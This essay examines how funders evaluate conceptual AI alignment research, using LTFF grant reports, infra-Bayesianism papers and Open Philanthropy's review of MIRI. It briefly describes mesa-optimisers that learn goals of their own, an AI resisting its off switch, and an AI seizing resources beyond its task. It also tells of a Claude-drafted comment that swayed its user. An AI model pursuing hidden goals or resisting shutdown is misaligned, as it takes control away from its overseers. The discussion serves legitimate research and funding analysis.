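An insight can pass the test without being new. The argument in the strong paragraph is at least ten years old, and an evaluator who didn't know that might credit the researcher with discovering it. Only someone who knows the literature can check whether an insight is new.

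Failing the test doesn't prove that the researcher had no insight, because someone who could write the strong paragraph might have written the weak one in a rush before a deadline. The evaluator should send the four questions before drawing any conclusion. A researcher who already knows what the strong paragraph would say can write it in less than an hour.

### Saying in advance what would count

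Habryka partly did this in 2021, when the LTFF gave $80,000 to Logan Strohl. Strohl had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, and was developing a method to help researchers in alignment and other young fields with philosophically confusing questions. Strohl called it "naturalism", after nineteenth-century naturalists. It involves observing something patiently for a long time when your existing concepts are misleading. Strohl had published only the first post of a planned series.

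Habryka thought the project would probably not produce much value, but he funded it because he saw some chance that it would help many future alignment researchers in a way that few other projects could. In his experience, people thinking about the long-term future found the open problems too big and ill-defined to make progress on, and he considered this a more serious bottleneck than a shortage of researchers. The method was also related to Focusing, Eugene Gendlin's technique for putting vague feelings into words, which alignment researchers had often told Habryka was among the most useful techniques they knew.

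A reader of the payout report asked Habryka how he would tell whether the grant had gone well. He replied that this was difficult to evaluate so early, but he would mainly watch whether the people working with Strohl seemed to benefit, and whether they later cited the programme as a major influence on their research habits and careers. In the long run, he hoped some of the ideas would become common knowledge among researchers, as Focusing had. He also expected to try the material on his own research problems, and perhaps to get colleagues and friends to try it and argue with them about which parts worked. He had already emailed Strohl some of the fund's internal discussion of what it hoped to see.

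For a method, the third step of the test is that other people try it on problems its author didn't choose, and the evaluator looks at what happens. Habryka said so before there were results to judge, so anyone considering a renewal could compare the results with what he said.

His criteria were loose, though. He gave no number of people and no date, and people who volunteer for a programme like this tend to say it helped. A stricter test would have been to name three researchers and ask each, a year later, for one decision the method had changed. Strohl's project was also easier to test than most conceptual work, because a colleague can try a thinking technique in a week. To test an insight about corrigibility the same way, the evaluator would need a colleague who was stuck on a related problem.

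### Whether this punishes early ideas

The obvious objection to this test is that good ideas often start as something the researcher can't yet state. Strohl's method is meant for areas where the available concepts are wrong, and researchers who must explain an idea in those concepts may talk themselves out of it. Byrnes couldn't name a single instinct that his theory explained until late 2023, and he would have failed most of this test a year earlier. Dai has a related worry about "illegible problems", crucial issues that almost nobody has noticed. A reader is unlikely to restate an insight about a problem they have never heard of. Researchers who know about the test may also start choosing small, precise claims over large, vague ones.

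Hubinger responded to a similar problem by offering some researchers "a sort of tenure". In May 2021 he explained a grant of $3,273 to David Reber, who wanted to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen had helped to design on paper. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project because he suspected that the design's guarantees would break down in deep learning. But he thought that researchers with a strong record should be free to pursue whatever excited them, even if the evaluator wasn't persuaded. He applied this reasoning to the grant because Cohen had such a record and would be working directly with Reber. The small sum also counted in the grant's favor.

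Tenure protects the early ideas of researchers who have already had good ones, but also makes it harder to notice when they have run out of ideas. A newcomer has no record to rely on, so a clear explanation may be their best chance.

Indirect benefits are another reason to fund someone whose insight is weak, and *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes hoping for a lot of them. If $25,000 moves someone from making AI more capable to making it safe, the effect on their career matters far more than the project. This is a sensible reason to make a first grant, but it doesn't apply to a theorist asking for a fourth year of funding, who has already changed careers.

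The objection is a good reason not to use the four questions as a pass mark, but they are still worth asking. A researcher with a vague idea can usually say which case bothers them or what they have stopped believing. If they can't, "I can't state it yet" is an acceptable answer, though the same answer three years in a row would be more worrying. Without a stated insight to judge, the evaluator has to rely on the researcher's record and other people's opinions.

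### When an AI may have written the update

A language model can rewrite the weak paragraph to look like the strong one in a few seconds, adding an abandoned belief and a condition for changing one's mind. A well-written insight is therefore weaker evidence than it was when Habryka read Strohl's application.

Most of the evidence on AI-written proposals comes from large public funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes research by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who found that applications to 12 funders rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for a European one. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part but accept there could be other explanations. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* raises the concern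 that funders designed their systems to assess human judgement and now receive text that simulates it.

Using a language model may also make the ideas less original. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 funded awards at two American science agencies. The researchers linked the use of language models to more generic ideas, which often repeated earlier projects. A theorist's update isn't much like a federal grant proposal, but a theorist who asks a model to fill out a half-formed thought may get back the closest idea that somebody else has already had.

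Applicants to effective altruist funders can also get help with the style. *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA* describes an AI tool for capable people who aren't fluent in those funders' "epistemic language". More than 100 people tried it within five days. The tool may well help good applicants who write bad proposals, but it also makes the right phrases less informative to an evaluator.

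In *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?*, Nick Laing (2026) asked the grantmaker Michael St Jules whether he would be happy to receive an application written entirely by AI. St Jules preferred human writing because he found it hard to tell whether the AI had written up the applicant's own reasoning or supplied the reasoning too. He regards a grant as a bet on the person's abilities as well as on the project. He added that an applicant could write every word themselves and still get all the ideas from an AI.

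Another exchange in the same discussion shows how an evaluator might separate an author's opinion from a model's with a single question. Evander H. used the AI model Claude to draft a comment that described AI writing as just an efficiency tool and words as a delivery mechanism. Laing politely asked whether Evander really believed this. Evander wrote the next reply without AI and conceded, "I was wrong and influenced by Claude!"

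Software that detects AI writing can't test a stated insight. The staff of *Lightcone Commons* attach a score from the detector Pangram to every application. The Effective Altruism Forum, where some researchers post their updates, now scans every new post and labels it with the amount of AI writing it contains (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). These scores estimate whether a person or an AI chose the words. Laing described a French Canadian who gives an AI his bullet points because he is nervous about his English, then corrects the draft because the AI often adds slightly different arguments. A detector might well flag his writing, although the ideas are his. A theorist who skipped the corrections would be sending the funder an argument that wasn't their own.

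A short call is probably the best check. The evaluator can bring a new case, such as the bounced email, and ask the researcher to work through it aloud. Anyone who understands the insight should be able to do this, even if an AI wrote the update or helped find the idea. Some good theorists think slowly and dislike improvising, so the evaluator should allow for long silences.

### Funders who read with AI

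Evaluators also have good reasons to want AI help. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked assessors to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The assessor who wrote the post said this wasn't feasible. The fund's software also gave each application an AI-generated name, and many of the names were confusing.

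In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz was more positive about the same fund's 2026 round. He thought better tools, including AI, had helped a lot, but he still had over 200 applications to deal with and could not keep them all in his head. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a generous budget for AI models and lets them decide how to use it.

It is hard to tell whether a model is good at this. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test based on four years of the funder's own decisions. The staff measured how closely human reviewers' rankings matched those decisions, then asked whether an AI could do as well. They acknowledged that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist. A model that passes such a test has learned the funder's taste, including its blind spots, so a theorist with an unfashionable idea has little reason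 to trust it.

Thorne (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, alters proposals in controlled ways and examines the AI's reviews, an approach that would suit claimed insights better. A funder could remove the sentence about the broken switch from the strong paragraph and see whether the model's rating fell. If it didn't, the model was probably rating the prose.

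Rees and Wilsdon advise funders against restrictions on applicants' use of AI, which they think would be impossible to enforce. They suggest using AI to find candidates whose records match their claims. A model could similarly search a theorist's old posts and applications for the belief they say they have abandoned. It could also suggest new cases for the third step. Asking it what a vague paragraph means is riskier, because it may produce a sensible insight that the researcher never had. St Jules said he would insist on personally reading enough of an application to settle the decision. For a claimed insight, that may be only a paragraph.

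## Reading the published work

An update takes perhaps half an hour to read, but the posts, papers and code behind it can take weeks. An evaluator with only a few hours has to choose which of these to read and decide what conclusions they support. Good published work shows that a researcher can think carefully about a subject, but it usually doesn't show whether the subject deserves another year of funding.

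### Reviews and explanations

When Gleave evaluated Adam Shimi's plan to formalise goal-directedness, he singled out one of Shimi's several posts, a literature review, in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. He thought it was an excellent introduction, with a useful way of sorting people's reasons for studying the topic. He also called it a good example of research distillation (making existing research easier to understand), which he thought universities and the big AI companies gave people too little reason to do. He wasn't sure the field was large enough to need much distillation yet.

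A good review shows that its author has read the field and can distinguish positions that other people confuse. That is useful preparation for writing a definition, and Gleave treated it that way. But many people can sort other people's definitions without ever producing a good one. An evaluator also can't learn from a review whether a definition would make any AI system safer.

Gleave's main concern was Shimi's earlier research on distributed computing, which had only six citations. The papers had appeared at reasonable conferences, including one that Gleave understood to be among the best in that field, but he didn't know the subject well enough to judge them. He relied mainly on his impressions of the newer AI work. That seems right, because a citation count in distributed computing measures whether specialists there found a result useful, which has little to do with clearing up confusion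 about goals.

Gleave's other reasons were mostly about Shimi's circumstances. He set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. It helped that Shimi had research experience from his doctorate and was looking for a job at an organisation, which the pandemic had made difficult. Hubinger, who took no part in the vote, was also informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week, and Gleave valued the accountability and independent perspective this gave. Someone considering a renewal could have asked Hubinger how those conversations had gone, then checked whether Shimi had attempted a definition, since a second literature review, even a good one, would have been a worrying sign.

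Explanatory writing is easier to judge when the evaluator has used it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka explained why he supported a $10,000 grant to Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate who had co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser is a system that has learned in training to plan towards a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Habryka was still using the paper's terms months later, which he said wasn't true of most terminology in the field. He guessed that he would have needed many months to put the ideas together himself. He also praised the paper's high ratio of insight to formalism.

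Another evaluator can't check any of this, because it is about Habryka's own thinking, but an applicant would find it hard to fake. It still left him unsure exactly what Skalse had contributed to the paper. A clear account of how an AI might acquire its own goal also doesn't show how often training will produce such an AI.

### Thinking in public

David Manheim's first LTFF grant, $30,000 in 2019, funded a few months' work on how governments and companies affect the risks from advanced AI. Habryka wasn't excited about the project and doubted much of the academic study of international relations. He recommended the grant because he trusted Manheim's judgement, and much of his evidence for it was public. For example, Manheim had seen a very terse post by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once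 people aim at it, and the two then turned the post into a paper.

Habryka made this kind of openness close to a condition of support. He probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without Manheim's record of public discussion, and he would be "fairly hesitant" to recommend another if Manheim suddenly stopped. His worries about research on biological risks help explain why. People in that field were often reluctant to tell him what had convinced them, so he couldn't evaluate their reasoning. He feared information cascades, in which people adopt one another's conclusions without hearing the reasons, and everyone ends up agreeing on something nobody has checked. Manheim worked with two biorisk teams himself, but Habryka could at least read how he reasoned about other subjects.

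In 2021 the fund gave $80,000 to a project that Manheim co-led on the structure of risks from AI. Habryka quoted his old condition and said that nothing since had contradicted his opinion of Manheim, but that the new project felt "quite high-level and vague". This time the money was for a group, and he didn't know everyone in it. Manheim's writing was good evidence of his own ability, but the fund could learn little from it about his collaborators, or about whether their model of AI risk would be useful. Habryka's best guess was that the grant would give some promising researchers more time to think about AI risk without many constraints.

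A near-requirement like this is easy to check, and it gives other people a chance to correct the researcher. It also favours people who write quickly and enjoy arguing online, and not all good theorists do.

### Mathematics that few people can check

In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. Habryka wrote in the fund's *November 2020* (2020) write-up that he hadn't had the opportunity to understand her research agenda fully. He relied mainly on the views of other researchers, almost all of whom thought the agenda was worth pursuing. It was still the grant that excited him most in that round.

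He knew some of her other work, including research on inferring what people want from their behaviour, and said he had benefited from it. He also pointed to her critiques of other people's research. Reading critiques is a sensible way to assess a theorist whose proofs you can't follow. If she finds a real mistake in a post you do understand, you have learned something about her judgement, though nothing about her theory.

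The main public part of the theory had come out three months earlier, but Habryka didn't mention it in his write-up. Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel call it infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and updates its confidence in each as evidence comes in. The usual guarantees depend on one of those hypotheses being true. That is doubtful for an AI, which can't hold a full description of the world because the world includes the AI itself and other agents at least as complicated. On Filan's podcast, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a framework for dealing with this problem (Filan, 2021). Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and the learner picks the action with the best worst case.

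Kosoy kept posting after the grant, including a long status report in 2023, but the main papers took longer. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) runs to more than 140 pages and later appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which she wrote with Appel, came out in April. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) followed two months later, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted it for 2026. By then Kosoy was leading a small research group called CORAL and studying for a PhD at the Technion in Israel.

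An evaluator deciding on a renewal in late 2021 would have had a growing number of posts that hardly anyone could check, and none of these papers. Kosoy reportedly said in early 2023 that only three people in the world fully understood the original series.

Other people have worked hard to make infra-Bayesianism easier to read. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, includes an explanation that Shimi wrote in January 2021, a job advertisement for someone to help communicate the theory, and a $500 contest that Wentworth ran to get it explained in the language of game theory. A new set of introductions began in 2025. An evaluator can infer from this that the work takes a lot of effort to check and that several capable people thought it was worth the trouble. They can't infer that the theory is right, and the list also includes a mostly critical review from 2023.

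Journal and conference referees can help check the work, but they judge whether the mathematics is correct and interesting as learning theory, and have little reason to ask whether it helps with alignment. The papers can also be hard for an outsider to find because the terminology varies. Kosoy's forum post about the 2024 paper used the term "infra-Bayesian", but the paper's title used "imprecise", which she and Appel later changed to "robust".

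### What a theorem establishes

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) provides a recent example of a formal result. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the outcome. In the robust version, even the true hypothesis may give only a range for each option, and an adversary chooses within that range. Suppose option A pays an average of between 40 and 90, and option B always pays 50. Someone who knew this, but not what the adversary would do, could guarantee 50 a round by choosing B, but the learner has to discover these payoffs. If it tries A 100 times while the adversary pays 40, it earns 1,000 less than it would have by choosing B, and this shortfall is called its regret.

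Kosoy and Pathak prove that in a version of the problem with linear rewards and constraints, a learner can keep its regret, or total shortfall, to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the limit on total regret is only about ten times higher, so the limit on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The learner also runs in a reasonable time. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for solving them.

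A reader who trusts the proof can rely on all of this. But in the example, a learner that always chose B would have no regret even if A would have yielded 90. A theorem can't settle whether that is the right standard for an AI, and this one doesn't show that alignment depends on finding efficient learners of this kind. Kosoy and Pathak cite that idea as a suggestion and call their paper a small step. An evaluator who can't follow the proof can still ask them to defend the suggestion.

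Code tests whether the definitions are complete enough to run. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems. The theory uses infinite sets of possibilities, which a computer can't store, but they found that they only had to store each set's corner points. They also showed that the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one when each of its hypotheses specifies exact probabilities.

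In one test, the agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners. This is reassuring about the code, but an agent built to maximise its worst case should do well on that measure. The test problems were also tiny compared with those modern AI systems handle. An evaluator might be more interested that 15 people from outside CORAL thought the theory worth implementing nearly six years after the first posts.

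Several funders also thought it was worth supporting. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked Manifund's donors to pay for a third researcher at CORAL. She reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from the LTFF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British government's research agency ARIA, among others. The request raised nothing. When asked about the team's track record, she wrote only that she and Appel had produced much relevant research over the years, alone and with others. That is fair, but donors who didn't know the papers would have had to find them.

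### When an AI may have found the proof

AI systems now prove major theorems, including some that specialists had attempted for decades. A long, correct proof submitted in late 2026 is as good a reason to believe the theorem as one from 2020, but it is weaker evidence that the author has rare skill and worked hard, because they may have spent only an afternoon on it. The choice of what to prove is now better evidence of a researcher's ability. For example, Kosoy and Pathak had to decide to measure the learner against a worst case and to look for the point where the problem becomes intractable. AI may have helped with such choices too, so it is better for an evaluator to ask in conversation why a theorist chose their definitions and what they would have concluded if the theorem had turned out to be false.

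The same systems should make it easier to check work like Kosoy's. A funder in Habryka's position could probably have an AI translate much of a long proof into a form that software can verify, so the few human experts could focus on debating the definitions. But a theorist who asks for a year's stipend mainly to prove a list of conjectures now has a weaker case than they would have had in 2020.

### Counting, polish and silence

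Post counts can mislead even within a single project. LessWrong's list has eight posts from the original infra-Bayesian series, published over two days in August 2020, and five of them are sections of proofs. The 140-odd-page paper from 2024 is one entry on the same list.

Upvotes mostly measure how many people understood and liked a post. On the same list, a beginner's video series about the theory has 140 points, the job advertisement has 130, and the post announcing the 2024 paper has 40. The videos may well have been more useful to most readers, but an evaluator who judged research by points would rank the job advertisement above the paper.

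Mathematics can also make work look more finished than it is. In a note to the August 2019 report, Habryka wrote that much of technical academia rewards people for making their writing hard to understand and filling it with impressive mathematics. He quoted Yudkowsky on Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to its off switch. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still thought it was a lot of conceptual progress, because anyone who had seen it knew not to try the obvious approach. He was less impressed by a later journal paper that Armstrong co-wrote on a related problem. He thought the authors had to remove the caveats and any mention of what was incomplete to get it published. If he is right, an evaluator should read the rough posts as well as the paper, to learn from the caveats what remains to be done.

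A lack of comments is easy to mistake for failure. LessWrong's list shows no comments on any of the five proof posts. Readers may have checked the proofs and found nothing wrong, or they may not have checked them at all. Habryka had a similar problem in 2019 when he recommended $41,000 for AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers. He thought it was a very positive sign that everyone at its second camp had produced something others could inspect, such as a write-up or a code repository. But he hadn't seen any alignment researchers comment on the work, perhaps because a repository takes so long to understand. His expectations were low, but he said he had no positive evidence that the work was bad.

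When the camp applied again in 2021, Habryka sent a survey to some past participants and talked to others who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and nobody reported noticing substantial harm, though he still thought the camp needed better mentoring. Nuño Sempere, who later reviewed some of the fund's grants, found that some outputs existed but were hard to find.

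### Drafts and work that stays private

A count of published work also misses drafts. When Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting and strategy, applied for a third LTFF grant in 2021, the main results of her first two were one finished report and one draft. Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, had read the report, which compared the brains of primates and birds. He skimmed the draft, which compared biological evolution with deep learning. He thought McCaslin handled fuzzy evidence well but that both pieces had too few data points, and he supported a grant of $80,401. A grantmaker can't tell from a draft whether the researcher will finish it or whether the conclusion will survive criticism. Eth advised her to share more unfinished work, partly because he thought her research hadn't received the attention it deserved.

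Some researchers have good reasons to keep results private. A theory of how agents learn may help people build stronger agents as well as control them. In her Manifund proposal, Kosoy wrote that CORAL's research might lead to competitive new learning algorithms and to a formal account of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. A theorist who made real progress on either might reasonably share it with only a few colleagues.

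Ideas can also be too immature to publish. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now opens with a note that advises newcomers against starting there, partly because the notation is obsolete. Other people had begun explaining the theory within five months, so some readers probably learned a version that Kosoy and Appel later changed. Still, the two might have waited years for feedback if they had held the sequence back until the notation was settled.

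If there is no public paper to read, a funder can ask to see unpublished work. Lee Sharkey, who applied to the LTFF in 2020 to study ways of monitoring an AI's internal processes, showed the fund preliminary work on a related subject. Bergal found it interesting and took it as a sign that he would make progress on his own. If the work is too technical for the evaluator, someone outside the fund can read it in confidence. The LTFF did something like this for a PhD student who didn't want a personalised public report. It asked the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah to review the grant, and he thought it was clearly above the bar for funding.

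A private talk may be even better. When Bergal explained a grant for Filan's podcast, she wrote that she had sometimes understood research better from a talk than from the paper, and that informal conversation could reveal more about why researchers did the work and how confident they were in it. A researcher with a secret result can usually say what problem it concerns and why they are withholding it. They can also agree on a date to reconsider, because others may have published the same idea by then.

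## Asking other researchers for their opinion

An evaluator who has read the update and some of the papers may still not know whether the work is good. Another researcher can sometimes work out in twenty minutes what would take the evaluator weeks of reading. But the evaluator then has to decide how far to trust that researcher, who may have poor judgement or be the applicant's friend, mentor or rival.

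### Whom the LTFF asked

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports often mention references but rarely include how many people gave them or what the managers asked. Managers mostly asked researchers they already trusted or people who had worked with the applicant. In the fund's May 2021 report, Habryka wrote that he had a substantial number of highly positive references for Strohl's thinking method. Some came from Strohl's time at the Center for Applied Rationality and others from people involved in the early stages of the new programme. The second group could comment on the method itself, though people who join a programme that early probably already like the idea.

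Sometimes the best-informed person had a stake in the answer. When Reber applied to work on Cohen's cautious agent, Hubinger asked Cohen about him, though Cohen stood to gain a funded collaborator. Cohen was excited to work with Reber and thought he would probably do more theory later, which Hubinger valued more than the demonstration.

A positive reference can be weak evidence if nobody follows it up. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Habryka explained a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study AI safety before starting a PhD. Habryka had received generally positive reviews of Lummis's work but hadn't had time to examine them in detail. He said this was probably the grant he felt least confident about that round, and that he would have talked to Lummis if he'd had slightly more time. He accepted less checking partly because the grant was the smallest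 of the round.

The Long-Term Future Fund also had advisers, who in December 2020 were Nick Beckstead and Nicole Ross, according to the introduction to the fund's question session that month. Managers consulted other people when a subject was outside their expertise. Bergal, for example, largely deferred to colleagues in physics and biological risk about a plan to destroy viruses with pulses of light.

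The fund sometimes asked an outsider to review a grant because the public couldn't check it. In 2021 it gave $33,000 to an alignment researcher who wanted to stay anonymous. Hubinger was only moderately excited about the project, and his support depended heavily on the applicant's collaborators at a large safety organisation. For extra accountability, the fund asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to look at the grant, and he thought it looked "pretty solid." The published review was thin, but donors learned from it that somebody outside the fund had seen the proposal and didn't object.

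### When the evaluator knows the applicant

In a field this small, the manager who understands a proposal often knows its author. Managers with a conflict of interest can recuse themselves, which means staying out of the vote and the final discussion. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, Gleave recused himself from a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a PhD student, and Bergal did the same for AI Impacts, where she was a contractor. Gleave and Habryka stayed out of the decision on Filan's podcast.

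The fund's draft policy of February 2020, *Request for Feedback*, was cautious about requiring recusal because the managers expected to make many grants to people they had dealt with before. It required recusal if the applicant was a manager's current romantic partner or close relative. It required only disclosure if the two shared a house, had spent more than 50 hours on a joint project, or were close friends, which the draft defined as spending about four hours a month together. An ordinary friendship required neither.

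Several readers thought this was too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and active collaborators, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Others asked why a manager with a conflict of interest couldn't share what they knew and let colleagues vote.

Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers had enough context to assess a grant, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The fund as a whole could spend no more than about an hour on each application. If the manager with context stepped aside, the others would either reject the grant or take that manager's word for it, in which case their votes would mostly reflect their trust in that manager. He preferred to let managers with weak conflicts vote, but to look for more references when they were a grant's only strong supporters.

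If three grantmakers have all heard about a theorist from the same colleague, their opinions of the theorist aren't independent. Extra references help only if they come from people who didn't also get their opinions from that colleague.

A recused manager could also still act as a reference. In 2021 the Center for Human-Compatible AI asked for money to keep two research engineers. Gleave, a student at the centre, didn't vote, but he told the other managers early on that he had found the engineers' work quite helpful. He was well placed to know, and it would have been silly not to ask him, but his opinion still helped a grant to his own research group.

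### Alexander Turner's three grants

References mattered most when they disagreed with a manager's own opinion. Alexander Turner received three LTFF grants of $30,000. He was a PhD student at Oregon State University, so he wasn't strictly an independent researcher, but his work was largely theoretical and the same manager explained all three decisions.

Turner worked on impact measures, which penalise an AI for side effects. In his first application he asked how to write an equation for an agent's effect on its environment, so that an AI told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop. His own proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalises the AI for actions that change how well it could achieve other goals. Taking over a steelworks would make many other goals easier to achieve, so the penalty would be large.

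Habryka liked the way Turner worked. Turner had publicly reviewed a long series of math textbooks, asked early on what he should study, and started proposing solutions well before he had covered the usual background. He had also begun working with DeepMind's safety team. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much progress on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and a variety of other researchers agreed.

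Other people whose judgement the grantmaker trusted were excited about the work, and he called talking to them a necessary part of the grant. Without their endorsement, he thought he would have recommended less money or none. He would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches and bringing dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He said he was mostly deferring to others because he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view in this case.

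Habryka had heard from both sides and sided with the enthusiasts. That seems right for a $30,000 grant to a student, because disagreement among people who understand the field leaves some chance that the work will prove valuable. But he didn't say who the enthusiasts were, how many there were, or what had excited them. A reader can't tell whether they had checked Turner's mathematics, or whether several of them had got their opinion from the same conversation.

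The fund made the second grant in January 2020, to study when and why AI designs would seek power over their environment. By then Habryka had followed Turner's work closely for most of a year and was quite happy with its quality. He was more convinced that Turner knew about the philosophical problems with impact measures and would handle them correctly. He was still sceptical of the approach, but substantially more open to the possibility that it would produce interesting insights. He also argued that pursuing a promising idea is generally more valuable when many people doubt it, because otherwise perhaps nobody will pursue it.

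The references had improved too. In 2019 Habryka reported that people were excited about Turner's work, whereas now several had told him it had changed how they thought about alignment. The later reports are better evidence, because an evaluator can ask those people what they used to think. Habryka also praised the effort Turner had put into a series of posts explaining his ideas, at a time when many researchers left theirs hard to understand. The clear explanations probably also made the references better informed, since more people could understand the work they were asked about.

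The third application, reported in May 2021, was for continuing and possibly finishing the formal work on side effects. Habryka wrote that he hadn't investigated it in much additional detail, because he had examined the first two much more closely and the case for this one was very similar. He added two sentences of new material, saying that Turner's research still seemed pretty good, that Turner had helped other promising researchers get started, and that several researchers had said his work was valuable to them. The rest of the write-up quotes the earlier reports, including the original doubts, and Habryka said he hadn't changed his mind substantially since September.

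The brief renewal was a sensible way to save time, since a manager who has followed someone's work for two years doesn't need to start again. But a brief renewal also carries forward any mistake in the first decision, and that decision rested on endorsements nobody outside the fund could examine. Checking with one new referee who hadn't been among the original enthusiasts would have taken little time. Habryka may have heard from people like that in 2021, though he didn't say so.

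### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The most thorough public example of asking experts about conceptual alignment research is the review Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) carried out in 2016, when it was considering its first grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year, and the same process would be too expensive for any funder to use for a $30,000 stipend. But it was a structured review of theoretical work, and much of it is public.

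MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to learn what an additional researcher might contribute. This also avoided a conflict of interest, because Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI and might have worked on some of the older papers.

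Open Philanthropy had each of MIRI's four written papers reviewed by two of its four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). It also commissioned seven computer science professors and a graduate student as external reviewers, though for one of the papers it found only one outsider with the right background. The fifth result, logical induction, wasn't written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it, after hearing it presented in person. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss everything.

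Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the different questions that internal and external reviewers answered. The external academics assessed novelty, technical quality and clarity, and estimated how hard it would be for somebody else to get the same results, on a scale from a month's work for one of their graduate students to six months' work for one of a few people in the field. The internal advisers concentrated on safety. They had to say whether the obstacle MIRI wanted to overcome was real, how far the paper helped, whether another approach would be better, and how the work might turn out to be relevant or irrelevant to future AI systems.

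Separating the two sets of questions was useful because the answers could differ sharply. One paper was about software that replaces itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must then be able to do the same for its own successor. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of the kind used for such proofs can't prove its own consistency, which makes it hard for a program to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The paper describes working software that allows such checks to be stacked, up to a limit someone sets in advance.

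The external reviewer guessed that about 20 people could have started on this project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. They also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One adviser thought the paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use formal proof only when it was convenient. The other adviser doubted that the obstacle was real but considered the paper about as promising as other safety proposals.

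The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, was about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before working them out. For example, it seems reasonable to say there is a one in ten chance that some extremely distant digit of pi is a 7. Under standard probability theory, the chance must be zero or one, because the answer is already determined. *Inductive Coherence* defines a way of assigning probabilities that respects certain logical relationships between claims, and proves that a program could eventually carry it out.

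Neither external reviewer was impressed. One noted that the program would be impossibly slow and that someone who stopped it early couldn't know how close its answer was to the final one. The other wanted natural examples in which it did better than earlier methods. Neither answered one of the review's most useful questions, how hard the result would have been for others to obtain. The first left it blank, and the second said they couldn't judge.

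An internal reviewer objected that the paper seemed to be more about making reasoning powerful than about making it safe, a point that a pure mathematician might have missed. The reviewer argued that an AI can overlook a pattern and still be safe if it knows that it is uncertain, while one that would eventually reach the right answer can be dangerous if it acts before then. But the reviewer also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

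Open Philanthropy concluded that most of the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

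On this basis the funder decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. The funder still gave $500,000. It was unsure of its own technical assessment, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted a wider range of approaches in the field, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and thought MIRI's staff should be compensated for the time they had spent on the review. Even after the reviews, the funder's staff believed they could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

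### MIRI's reply

MIRI had predicted that even if it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, a bad review was weak evidence against its work, but any researcher with a bad idea could make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the review, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

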